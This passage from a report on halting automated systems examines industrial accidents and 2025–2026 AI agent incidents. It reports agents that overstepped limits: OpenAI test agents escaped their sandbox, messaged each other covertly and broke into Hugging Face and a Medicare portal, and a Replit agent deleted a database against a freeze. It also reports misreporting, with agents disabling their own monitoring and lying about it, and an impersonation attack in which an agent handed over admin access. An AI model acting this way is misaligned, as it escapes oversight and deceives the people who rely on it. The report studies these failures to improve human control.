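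The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is also weaker than it looks from the sepsis figures alone. On the news task, diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The model that read the sepsis transcripts had the outcome of each run, which could have influenced its judgements, although it had to support each one with a quotation. All five models came from one company, which employs two of the four researchers, and agents built on other models may behave differently.

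The retailer has a similar problem, because the clerk, the IT department, the head of purchasing and the umbrella maker could each reasonably assume that one of the others is dealing with the orders.

### People who watch machines

A person supervising automation may never consider stopping it because they don't notice that something is wrong. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours, a task meant to imitate watching a radar screen, and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour. An agent's activity log is duller than a radar screen, and a night shift is much longer than two hours.

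People also stop checking for themselves when a machine appears to be doing it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students using it missed the event about 41% of the time, while students without an aid missed the same events about 3% of the time. Both groups could see the events on their gauges. The participants were students rather than trained pilots, though the retailer's clerk may well have had no more training.

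This makes it risky to treat a human overseer as a safeguard. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) reviews 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, such as those used in decisions about benefits or bail. Green concludes that people generally cannot do what these policies expect. He also argues that the policies do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes. He would require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works before relying on it.

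His review concerned governments and mostly decisions about individuals, but the argument also applies to a business that uses an agent. The retailer can truthfully tell its suppliers that a member of staff monitors the agent at all hours. Green's test would require more evidence, perhaps from feeding the agent false stock records one night and measuring how long the clerk took to stop it.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares a human operator to the part of a car that is designed to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. The operator protects the technology and the company behind it by taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The person nearest the machine when it fails is the easiest to identify, while the decisions that caused the failure may have involved many people over several years.

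Employers usually promise to protect people who stop work from reprisal, but Elish's point complicates that promise. The clerk also risks blame for letting the agent run, even though the fault lies in stock records that someone else maintains. Since either choice could bring blame, the clerk will probably choose the one that is easier to defend on Monday morning. That usually means leaving the agent on if the company approved it and it has been right on most other nights.

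## What accident investigations found about stops that came late or went wrong

Most of the workers and pilots in the last section carried on without harm, which is partly why they did so. Accident investigators study the rare cases that ended badly. They interview the people involved and reconstruct events almost minute by minute, so their reports can show who saw the danger, who had the right and the means to stop, and what got in the way. In four of the six accidents here, people let a dangerous activity run too long. In the other two, both on railways, the machine stopped promptly and the trouble came afterwards.

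### Why Piper Alpha's neighbours kept pumping

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. At about 10 p.m. on 6 July 1988, gas leaked from a pipe where workers had removed a valve for maintenance, and it exploded. The fire burned Piper's own oil and oil leaking from the main pipeline to shore. Two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, shared this pipeline and kept pumping oil into it. The disaster killed 167 people. The British government set up a public inquiry under Lord Cullen, a judge, and published his report in November 1990 (Hansard, 1990).

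SINTEF's *Rammebetingelser som bakenforliggende faktorer for ulykker*, a Norwegian study of the conditions behind several major accidents, draws on Cullen's report to describe events on Claymore. Claymore's manager learned of Piper's distress call almost at once. He had the means to stop production, and the emergency manual of Occidental, which ran both platforms, allowed him to do so on his own initiative. He later testified that his subordinates could have stopped it too.

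Claymore's production chief raised a shutdown with the platform's manager at about 10:15, 10:20 and 10:30. The manager kept pumping, at first because the pressure in the pipelines was steady and later because he thought Piper's fire pumps, which weren't working, could control the blaze.

Shortly before 11, Claymore's manager was speaking by satellite link to a senior Occidental manager onshore when the production chief shouted through the radio room that Piper was engulfed in flames. Claymore's manager testified that he then decided on his own to shut down, but the onshore manager testified that he ordered it. Cullen concluded that the shutdown resulted from the order, and that Claymore's manager had not wanted to take responsibility for shutting down. Even then, Claymore shut down gradually, over about ten minutes, to avoid trouble with its compressors, although an emergency shutdown would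 have taken effect immediately.

Claymore's manager waited partly because the company's procedures encouraged him to. Each platform could automatically shut down only its own systems, so under the manual, the platform in trouble was supposed to tell the others when to stop. The first explosion wrecked Piper's control room and disrupted the telephones. Claymore's manager said he would have shut down if Piper had asked. A serious incident on Piper in 1984, when nobody asked Claymore to stop, also influenced him.

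The other platforms would have had to shut down very early to make a clear difference. At about 10:20 the gas pipeline from Tartan burst at Piper and released about three tonnes of gas per second, according to IChemE's *Loss Prevention Bulletin 261*. Cullen thought the pipeline would probably have burst later if the other platforms had already stopped producing oil, but he was less sure that stopping after 10:20 would have helped. If Claymore's manager had agreed to the first request at 10:15 and chosen the same ten-minute shutdown, it would have finished after the pipeline burst.

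Cullen recommended that regulators require each operator to have a procedure for shutting down a platform when continued production could worsen an emergency on a connected platform. He also wanted connected platforms to have consistent emergency procedures, and thought regular training for major accidents would have prevented much of the delay. A cloud firm that halts an agent only when the customer asks has the same weakness as Claymore, because the fault that makes a halt necessary may also stop the customer from asking.

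### Who could disconnect Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that Transocean operated for BP. Eleven people died, and the well leaked for 87 days. The rig had an emergency disconnect system, designed to seal the well with cutting blades and release the rig so it could move away.

People on the rig disagreed about who could use it. The installation manager, who ran the rig while it was attached to a well, testified that he, the driller or the toolpusher (a drilling supervisor) could, and perhaps the captain in a real emergency. Awesome Stories, an educational website, quotes this testimony and that of a bridge officer who said nobody on the bridge had the authority. The U.S. Coast Guard concluded in its *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire,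 Sinking* (2011) that the captain had the authority but didn't know he did.

The rig's operations manual gave the captain overriding authority on safety, but Transocean's well-control manual gave him no defined role in a disconnect, according to the investigation report published by BSEE, the US offshore safety regulator.

Command of the rig was also split. The installation manager was in charge while the rig was attached to a well, and the captain was in charge when it was travelling or in an emergency. The Coast Guard traced this arrangement to a clerical error by the Marshall Islands, where the rig was registered. An emergency handover was supposed to be announced to the crew if possible, but nobody announced one that night. The Los Angeles Times' *Chaos described as BP hearings resume* (2010) reports that a witness acknowledged the company had no written policy on such handovers. The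 Coast Guard cites a section of the operations manual that described them, so perhaps the witness didn't know of it.

After the explosions, the supervisor responsible for the seabed equipment came to the bridge and said he was disconnecting. The captain told him to calm down and said they were not disconnecting. BP's representative first said that the crew had closed the well, then told the supervisor to press the disconnect button. He did, and the control panel appeared to run through its normal sequence, but the system had no hydraulic power, so the rig stayed attached to the well. About five minutes later the installation manager arrived, and the captain asked him for permission to disconnect.

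This exchange clearly shows confused command, but the confusion probably made little difference to the outcome, because the supervisor had gone ahead without the captain's approval and by then the equipment didn't respond. A disconnect would have had a better chance before the explosions, when only the drilling crew knew how serious the problem was. According to BSEE's report, the crew detected the flow at about 9:42 p.m., roughly six minutes before the gas alarms sounded on the bridge. The investigators found no evidence that anyone tried to disconnect from the driller's panel, and they couldn't ask the driller and toolpusher on duty why, because both had died.

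The bridge crew also had a way to shut down the engines, which could ignite gas. The officer who received the alarms did not use it because she had no training for several gas alarms at once and knew of no procedure that called for it. The U.S. Coast Guard thought an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions around the engine rooms. But the engines also powered the thrusters that held the rig above the well, and nobody had told her when to risk letting the rig drift and damage its connection to the well.

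The Coast Guard's investigators recommended rules that clearly designate one person in charge during both normal operation and emergencies. The US offshore rules described earlier now require companies to name the person who holds ultimate work authority.

### Repairing a leak with the oil still flowing

On 6 August 2012, workers at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, found a leak in a pipe carrying hot oil from the crude unit, which separates crude oil into lighter and heavier products. The pipe had no valve that could isolate the leak, so the only way to stop the flow was to shut down the unit. Instead, a group of operations managers, engineers and technicians looked for the source of the leak, hoping to clamp it. Firefighters stripped insulation from the pipe while oil still ran through it.

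About two and a half hours after workers found the leak, the pipe ruptured. A cloud of flammable vapour engulfed 19 people, then caught fire. All of them escaped and there were only six minor injuries, but about 15,000 residents sought medical treatment. The chairman of the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, said Chevron should have shut down the unit "as soon as a leak was observed" and moved workers to safety.

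The workers had the authority to stop work. But according to East Bay Express' *Chevron Management Failures Led to Massive August 2012 Explosion in Richmond*, the board found that Chevron's management encouraged staff to keep units running despite hazardous leaks, and that surveys showed workers were reluctant to use that authority. A firefighter who wanted to stop the job would also have had to overrule the managers and engineers already standing around the pipe. They knew about the leak, and their presence may have suggested that people better placed to make the decision were already handling it.

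Accounts of the board's findings conflict on whether the refinery had a rule for such leaks. The safety trade magazine ISHN reports in *CSB* that Chevron's procedure was to shut down before looking for the cause. East Bay Express reports that Chevron had no protocol for responding to leaks until after the fire. If ISHN is right, the staff ignored a rule, much as pilots ignore the rule on unstable approaches, and another rule would not be enough.

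CSB's *Chevron Final Investigation Report* (2015) covers stop-work authority in its analysis of the refinery's organisation, along with maintenance planning and inspection. The board also found that industry standards for evaluating and responding to leaks were deficient, according to AIHA's *CSB Drafts Recommendations to Improve Refinery Safety*. Since the fire, California has given the operator in charge of a refinery unit the power to shut it down. The operator no longer has to persuade a group of managers, but still has to be willing to act in front of them.

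### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

For about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, one of the largest share-trading firms in the United States, bought and sold shares that no customer had asked for. This is the closest precedent for a faulty AI agent, because the software placed real orders through the firm's own accounts faster than anyone could check them. The main official record is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's October 2013 order settling its case against Knight.

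In the days before, Knight had installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one of them. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. The old function split a customer's order into many small ones and was meant to stop when a counter showed that the total had been filled, but a change in 2005 had disconnected it from the counter. When the market opened at 9:30, the missed server ran the old function and sent orders without end. The retailer's agent has a similar fault. It keeps ordering umbrellas because the stock records never show that any have arrived.

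From about 8 a.m., Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error involving the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

Knight owned the servers and could have disconnected them without anyone's permission once trading started. But according to the SEC, the firm had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident. It relied mainly on its technology team, who tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made matters worse, because those servers still had the old function and started using it too.

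Automatic limits could have stopped the orders even if no one understood the fault. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to any control that would block further orders. The firm's main risk-monitoring tool displayed its positions but depended on a person to notice them. The software made more than four million trades in 154 stocks while handling just 212 customer orders, and Knight lost over $460 million. Exchanges later cancelled the trades in only a handful of those stocks, so a halt could not have undone most of the trades already made.

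The SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking the broker market access rule described earlier and required it to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

Knight's staff tried to restore an earlier version of the software, which is a common and sometimes good response to a fault but doesn't halt the system. Similarly, staff who return a misbehaving agent to its previous instructions or an older model are still running an agent they don't understand, with access to the same accounts. They could cut off its access first and then look for the fault.

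### When nobody answers the alarm

On 25 August 2013, smoke and a burning smell entered a London Underground train as it was leaving Holland Park station. A passenger operated an emergency alarm, and the train stopped with some of its carriages still beside the platform. More passengers then used the alarms. About four minutes passed before the driver opened the doors that were at the platform.

By then around 13 people, including children, had climbed out through the doors at the ends of the carriages. They reached the platform by going over the safety barriers between carriages, above electrified track. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that fear had spread because passengers perceived little or no response to the alarms, could not open the side doors and saw no staff on the platform.

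The passengers had the right to stop the train, and the alarm worked. But only the driver could open the doors, and the passengers, whose carriage was filling with smoke, couldn't tell whether he had understood what was wrong or was doing anything about it.

The investigators recommended improving the alarm equipment in the driver's cab and preparing drivers better for such incidents. They also wanted drivers to carry a radio when they left the cab, to stay in touch with the controllers who manage the line.

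A company that halts an agent may create the same kind of uncertainty. If the retailer stops its agent but doesn't answer the umbrella maker's email, the maker still doesn't know whether to cut the cloth. It might reasonably protect itself by refusing every order from the retailer, even one from a human buyer. A short reply confirming that the agent is off and that a named person is checking the orders would prevent this.

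### The train that rolled away after its engine stopped

On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer working alone parked a train carrying 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec. The town of Lac-Mégantic was at the bottom of the slope, about seven miles away. Canada's Transportation Safety Board investigated the accident that followed.

The train was held by hand brakes, which the engineer had set on seven vehicles, and by air brakes on the locomotives. He left one engine running to maintain the air brakes' pressure. Railway rules required the hand brakes to hold the train on their own, and required a test to prove it. He did the test with the locomotives' air brakes still on, so it could not show that the hand brakes were too weak. The board calculated that the train needed at least 17 hand brakes, and possibly as many as 26.

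Shortly before midnight, the running locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel, put out the fire and switched off the electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions required. The railway sent a track foreman, who had no background in operating locomotives. He and the firefighters discussed the train with the railway's traffic controller and then left.

With no engine running, air slowly leaked from the brakes. Just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It reached 65 miles per hour and derailed in the centre of Lac-Mégantic, where the oil caught fire and killed 47 people.

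The firefighters had the right and the means to stop the engine, and the locomotive fire justified doing so. They had no reason to know that the engine was keeping the brakes on. The engineer knew, but he had gone to a hotel for the night. The people at the scene confirmed that the fire was out, but nobody there checked whether the train would stay where it was.

The locomotive had a safety control that could have applied brakes along the whole train when the engine shut down, but the railway had not wired it to do so. The board concluded that rules about hand brakes were not enough and called for additional physical defences against runaway trains.

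Halting an agent may also end useful work. Suppose the retailer's agent reserves several lorries each afternoon and cancels the ones it doesn't need at midnight. If the clerk stops it at ten in the evening, the umbrella orders end, but every spare reservation becomes a paid booking. Before anyone relies on the stop button, the retailer needs to know which of the agent's tasks someone must take over.

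### Different failures need different remedies

The six accidents involve several distinct failures, and most involve more than one.

| Accident | Main failure | What else contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Piper Alpha | Means held by someone else: the neighbouring platforms controlled their own flow, and Piper could no longer ask them to stop | A manager reluctant to take responsibility; a slow shutdown to protect equipment |
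| Deepwater Horizon | Unclear command over the disconnect | No hydraulic power when someone tried it; no procedure for stopping the engines |
| Chevron Richmond | Cost of stopping: a small leak against the loss of a whole unit | Managers and engineers already at the scene; an attempt to repair first |
| Knight Capital | Repair before stopping | Unread warnings; a limit that blocked nothing |
| Holland Park | No acknowledgement of the alarm | Doors that only the driver could open |
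| Lac-Mégantic | No safe state after the engine stopped | Nobody at the scene who knew how the brakes worked |

Knight's staff controlled the servers, and disconnecting them for an hour would have cost far less than $460 million, so the usual explanations for a late stop do not fit. The staff seem to have treated the problem as a fault to repair, and nobody had set a point at which they should give up and disconnect. The group at Richmond made a similar choice when it looked for a leak to clamp. In both cases the people closest to the problem had the skills to fix it, which may have made stopping seem unnecessary.

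Giving more people the right to stop would have helped in few of these cases. It might have helped on Deepwater Horizon's bridge, but only before the system lost power. People on the platforms near Piper Alpha and workers at Richmond already had the right. People at Holland Park and Lac-Mégantic used theirs at once, but at Holland Park they got no reply, and at Lac-Mégantic they had no one who understood the consequences.

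Several investigators wanted organisations to decide more in advance, by naming the person in charge or specifying what should trigger a shutdown. A manager like Claymore's could then cite a rule instead of relying on his own judgement. But someone still has to follow the rule, and Chevron's staff may have had one. An automatic control avoids that problem for faults that somebody has foreseen. Knight's $2 million limit would probably have ended its losses early if it had blocked orders. An automatic stop could not have been as simple on Deepwater Horizon, where shutting down the engines created another danger.

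### What investigations cannot show

Investigators choose accidents because something went badly wrong, so their reports cannot show how often people stop in time. Somebody at another refinery may have prevented a fire that same summer by shutting down a leaking unit, but prevented fires rarely lead to public inquiries. The reports also leave out most unnecessary stops. These six cases therefore cannot show whether people generally stop too late, or how many needless shutdowns a stricter rule would cause.

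Perez argues that failure in complex, tightly connected systems should be considered normal. The accidents show that serious failures can happen in very different industries, but showing that they are normal would require evidence of how often the same systems worked.

Hindsight also makes the right decision look more obvious than it was. The people around the Richmond leak knew only that oil was leaking, not that the pipe would burst, and some of them had probably seen crews repair leaks without a fire. Claymore's manager had been through an earlier emergency on Piper that did not require his platform to stop. Investigators can reconstruct what people knew at each moment, as Cullen did in detail, but they still decide which warnings to emphasise after learning which ones mattered.

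Investigators often cannot establish what an earlier stop would have achieved. The Coast Guard said only that shutting down Deepwater Horizon's engines might have avoided or delayed the explosions, and it could not identify with certainty what had ignited the gas. This matters when someone cites an accident to argue for a new power to halt a system, because the late stop may not have caused the deaths.

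The evidence about motives is weaker still. Many of those who made decisions on Piper Alpha and Deepwater Horizon died, and survivors had careers and reputations to protect. Cullen had to choose between two managers' accounts of the same telephone call. Knight settled with the SEC without admitting or denying its findings, so no court tested them. The SEC was also looking for breaches of its own rule, and its order covers missing controls in much more detail than the technology team's discussions during those 45 minutes. The order therefore does not establish whether anyone at Knight suggested disconnecting the servers, or why the others might have disagreed.

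## Who stopped the AI agents and models that had to be halted in 2025 and 2026

The company that ran an AI agent often writes the most detailed account of how it went wrong, so these accounts call for more caution than a public inquiry's report. They still show who noticed a problem, who acted and how long it took. In most of these cases, somebody had a clear right from the start to stop the agent.

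### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI trained the models behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and ran the agents in its own research environment. Because it was the developer, deployer and operator, it could stop them without anyone's permission.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on isolation to contain them. The agents escaped by exploiting flaws in a shared software store, then used other people's login credentials that they found exposed online. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

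| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the store to exchange messages, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | The store has failed; staff find that agents had taken control of it, take it offline and cancel the agents' credentials |
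| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects the intrusion and removes the intruder |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
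| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the main model involved and its relatives |

The staff on call on 27 June had already traced the alert to a particular test, and they knew the agents were leaving each other messages and using the store as a route into the network. But a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so the staff may have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working.

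Stopping that run alone would probably not have prevented the attack, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from tests OpenAI launched later. OpenAI would also have had to keep the test switched off until it understood what the agents were doing.

OpenAI had a second chance to do this in early July, when the store's failure forced a pause. Staff rebuilt the store, blocked the weaknesses they had found and reported the main one to the firm that makes the software. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight. Some ran on a model that OpenAI had partly trained while the earlier messages and internet access were available, and they soon found a new way to exchange messages. OpenAI had repaired the software but was still running agents that had learned to look for a way around it. A safety review like the one California refineries must complete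 before a restart might have covered the agents as well as the store.

The people who decided also lacked information that others in the company had. A team had seen the messages in late May, and the responders saw them again on 27 June, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise their significance in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

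### How far Hugging Face stopped the attack

Hugging Face did not know the agents were OpenAI's and had no authority over them, so it could only shut them out of its own systems. Its AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and staff closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company reported the attack to law enforcement but still did not know which model was behind it.

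Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests. The requests contained real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish the victim of an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model it could run on its own machines, and used it to work through more than 17,000 recorded events.

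It is less clear that Hugging Face interrupted the attack at its height. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, examined about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many of these agents stopped early on 12 July, and the investigators do not know why. The agents came from two batches with different starting times, so a fixed time limit for each run doesn't easily explain why they stopped.

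Other agents were still taking data from Hugging Face early the next day. The company announced on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", after the intruder had spread through its systems over a weekend. Hugging Face closed the intruder's way back in, but the attack may already have been fading by then. If someone at OpenAI ended those runs on 12 July for an unrelated reason, they partly halted the attack without knowing about it.

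The agents themselves did not prevent the attack. They had developed conventions such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP" to coordinate their work, but Wijk and colleagues report that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks.

### How OpenAI found out that the agents were its own

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual activity involving the software store, but nothing yet connected that activity to Hugging Face.

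The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They solved one of the test's challenges three minutes before the halt began.

While cleaning up, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face account credentials among files the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled the credentials, which is how OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. A less open exchange could have delayed this discovery for weeks.

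OpenAI made its first public statement the next day. In an update on 29 July, OpenAI (2026) said it was working with outside security advisers and had arranged the METR and Redwood Research assessment.

Shutting down the models took longer than stopping the test. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work using the main model's family was shut down. OpenAI stopped all training and use of that model and its derivatives on 25 July, then shut down another saved version on 29 July after staff found it. Although OpenAI owned every copy and every machine, it took ten days from the first halt to shut down the last copy.

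OpenAI's report also confirms the stricter account of its 30-minute procedure, in which responders are expected to pause the activity if the evidence is still unclear after 30 minutes. OpenAI aims to notify responders within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem, so up to an hour could pass before a pause even if everyone is on time. That would still be much faster than on 19 July. The company plans to specify who may decide to pause an activity, notify affected parties and approve a restart, which suggests that this was unclear before.

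Wijk and colleagues, who took no payment and had access to over a thousand unredacted transcripts, investigated the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's response. Nobody outside the company has checked its account of that response in the same way. The advice of 27 June matters most here, and the description of it comes from OpenAI itself.

### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents on the day it linked them to the attack there. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, waited much longer to be told. Its case began in June, before the attack, and came to light only because of the attack.

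At around four or five in the morning of 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried to get non-public data from one health agency and failed, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out what followed, using emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November:

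- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident after a review of past training and test runs.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address where the public can report security problems to Services Australia.
- On 11 September, almost 36 hours later, staff saw the email during a daily check of the inbox.
- On 15 September, Services Australia confirmed the weakness.
- About nine days after the email, the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident.

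The agent's access probably ended because it finished its task or gave up. OpenAI reported no sign that the agent had set up continuing access, viewed patient records or deleted anything. The company discovered the activity about eight weeks later, when there was nothing left to halt. Only OpenAI's staff could have stopped the agent itself that night, and they would have needed monitoring that covered the run. Services Australia might have blocked the agent if it had noticed the unusual requests, but only from its own portal.

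OpenAI says it delayed because it wanted to finish investigating and then give the agencies a detailed account. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting, adds that the company now accepts it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response.

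A complete account is useful, but waiting for one left Services Australia unaware of the weakness in its portal and unable to fix it. The weakness remained after the agent had left, and someone else could have found it in the four weeks after OpenAI recorded the incident. A two-line warning in August, with details to follow, would have let Services Australia close the portal while OpenAI continued its investigation.

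The choice of inbox caused less of the delay, but it shows how poorly the two organisations were connected. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September. According to Marles, Altman did not mention the breach. The email then went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. Compton (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* the prime minister's "extreme concern" once he knew.

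How a company classifies an incident may also determine who hears about it. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI handled the Hugging Face breach through its conventional incident response process, but saw agents' activity on a wiki as another example of misaligned behaviour it had already documented. OpenAI said it was still notifying parties its models had affected less seriously. To a website's owner, an intrusion is a security incident even if the intruder's developer considers it a research finding.

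### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents doing internal coding work had interfered with the systems that monitor them. The agents had interpreted ordinary instructions from people as permission to do so.

In the first, on 3 October, an agent working on a repair switched off automatic alerts to the security team. It treated an earlier instruction not to send messages while searching Slack, the company's chat system, as a reason to do so. In the second, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent moving a program to a new setup removed the program's monitoring to match an example it was copying. It then falsely told the user that it had not.

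ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026), nothing stopped either run automatically. OpenAI has since revised a check that reviews its coding agents' actions.

The person who asked for quiet on Slack almost certainly did not mean to silence the security team, and may have had no right to do so. An agent working for that person should not have gained that right either, but it was technically able to change the alerts, and it treated an instruction about something else as permission. The same could happen at the retailer if the night clerk told the purchasing agent to stop sending routine emails and the agent also turned off the warning for repeated orders. The clerk would then have unknowingly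 lost a means of halting the agent.

A company could prevent this by letting neither the agent nor its user change the alerts. Only the security team could do so, through accounts the agent cannot use. The rule on US brokers' order checks works similarly. Separate control would also deal with the false denial, because staff could check the monitoring system instead of asking the agent whether it was still on.

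These two cases do not show that the agents were trying to avoid a halt. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour could be a "benign" kind of over-persistence, though it said it had no satisfying explanation yet. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not consider the cases its most severe. But the effect on the security team is much the same whatever the agents' motive.

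### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic withdrew two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under the US export-control order of 12 June 2026. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had to withdraw the models from everyone. They returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

The government had the legal authority, but only Anthropic could carry out the halt, which was much broader than the order. If the retailer's purchasing agent had run on Fable 5, it would have lost its model even if all the retailer's employees and suppliers were American. The retailer could not have prevented this by running its agent well, because the order was unrelated to the agent's work.

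A supplier can cut off one group of customers only if it knows who belongs to that group. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to suspend particular accounts, but Anthropic's difficulty was identifying which accounts to suspend. Checking every user's nationality in advance would have allowed a narrower halt, but it would have meant collecting identity documents from a great many people, including perhaps hundreds of employees on a single business account, for an order that might never come.

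Export controls are also a blunt way to deal with an agent already at work, because they govern access to the model and do not settle what should happen to a half-finished task, such as the spare lorry reservations described earlier.

### When users tell an agent to stop

Individual users have less power than a government, but they usually know better what their agent should be doing. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software from a user's instructions. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted his live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives.

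Lemkin had the authority to freeze his own project, but his freeze was only an instruction to the agent, and he complained afterwards that he had no way to enforce it. The agent also wrongly told him that he could not recover the data. He recovered it by restoring an earlier version, but he might not have tried if he had believed the agent.

Replit could have prevented the deletion by keeping the agent away from live data. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate test databases from live ones and offer a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss changes. Both measures limit what the agent can do, however it interprets an instruction.

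In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent to look through her email and suggest what to delete, but to wait for her approval. The agent, which used the open-source program OpenClaw, started deleting messages. She told it more than once from her phone to stop, but it carried on. She had to run to the computer it was on and end the program there.

Yue thought that her inbox had been too large for the agent's working memory, so the program had shortened the earlier conversation and dropped her instruction to wait for approval. That would explain why the agent began deleting, but not why it ignored her later messages. Those messages could halt the agent only if it followed them, whereas ending the program would stop it regardless. Yue was both deployer and operator, noticed the problem quickly and was willing to act, but she still had to be in the room with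 the computer to end the program.

These two people reported their own experiences, and both incidents spread widely because they were dramatic. The incidents provide little evidence of how often a typed instruction to stop works. It may work nearly every time, but users rarely post about an agent that stopped when they asked.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) describes the reverse problem, in which an agent shut down for someone who had no right to stop it. Twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting, sometimes as attackers, with AI agents that had email accounts, chat access and control of their own computers. One researcher changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent noticed the different account in a channel they already shared, but it accepted the name in a new private channel and followed instructions to shut itself down, delete files that held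 its memory and settings, and hand over administrator access.

This was one exchange in a study designed to find weaknesses, but it complicates proposals to let more people halt an agent. A short pause by a stranger may do little harm, but this stranger could also erase what the owner would need to restart the agent and take control of what was left. The retailer could let the umbrella maker pause its purchasing agent without letting the maker delete the agent's records or change who controls it. The retailer would need stronger proof of identity than a name in a chat window before allowing a deletion or a change of control.

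The table compares the formal right to halt with what people did in each case.

| Case | Who had the right to halt | Who acted | What delayed or distorted the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | OpenAI, over its agents; Hugging Face, over its own systems | Hugging Face shut the agents out; OpenAI stopped its tests about six days later | Staff did not think the earlier run needed stopping, and leaders did not recognise the warning signs |
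| Medicare portal | OpenAI, over its agent; Services Australia, over the portal | Probably nobody; the agent seems to have finished or given up | OpenAI noticed weeks later and took another four weeks to tell the agency |
| October monitoring cases | OpenAI's staff | Nothing stopped the runs automatically; OpenAI found the changes afterwards | The agents could change the monitoring and treated routine instructions as permission |
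| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The US government, for foreign nationals; Anthropic, for all users | Anthropic, for all users | Anthropic could not sort users by nationality |
| Replit database | Lemkin, over his project; Replit, over its service | Nobody before the deletion; Lemkin restored the data | The freeze was only an instruction to the agent |
| Meta researcher's email | Yue | Yue, at her computer | The agent ignored messages from her phone |
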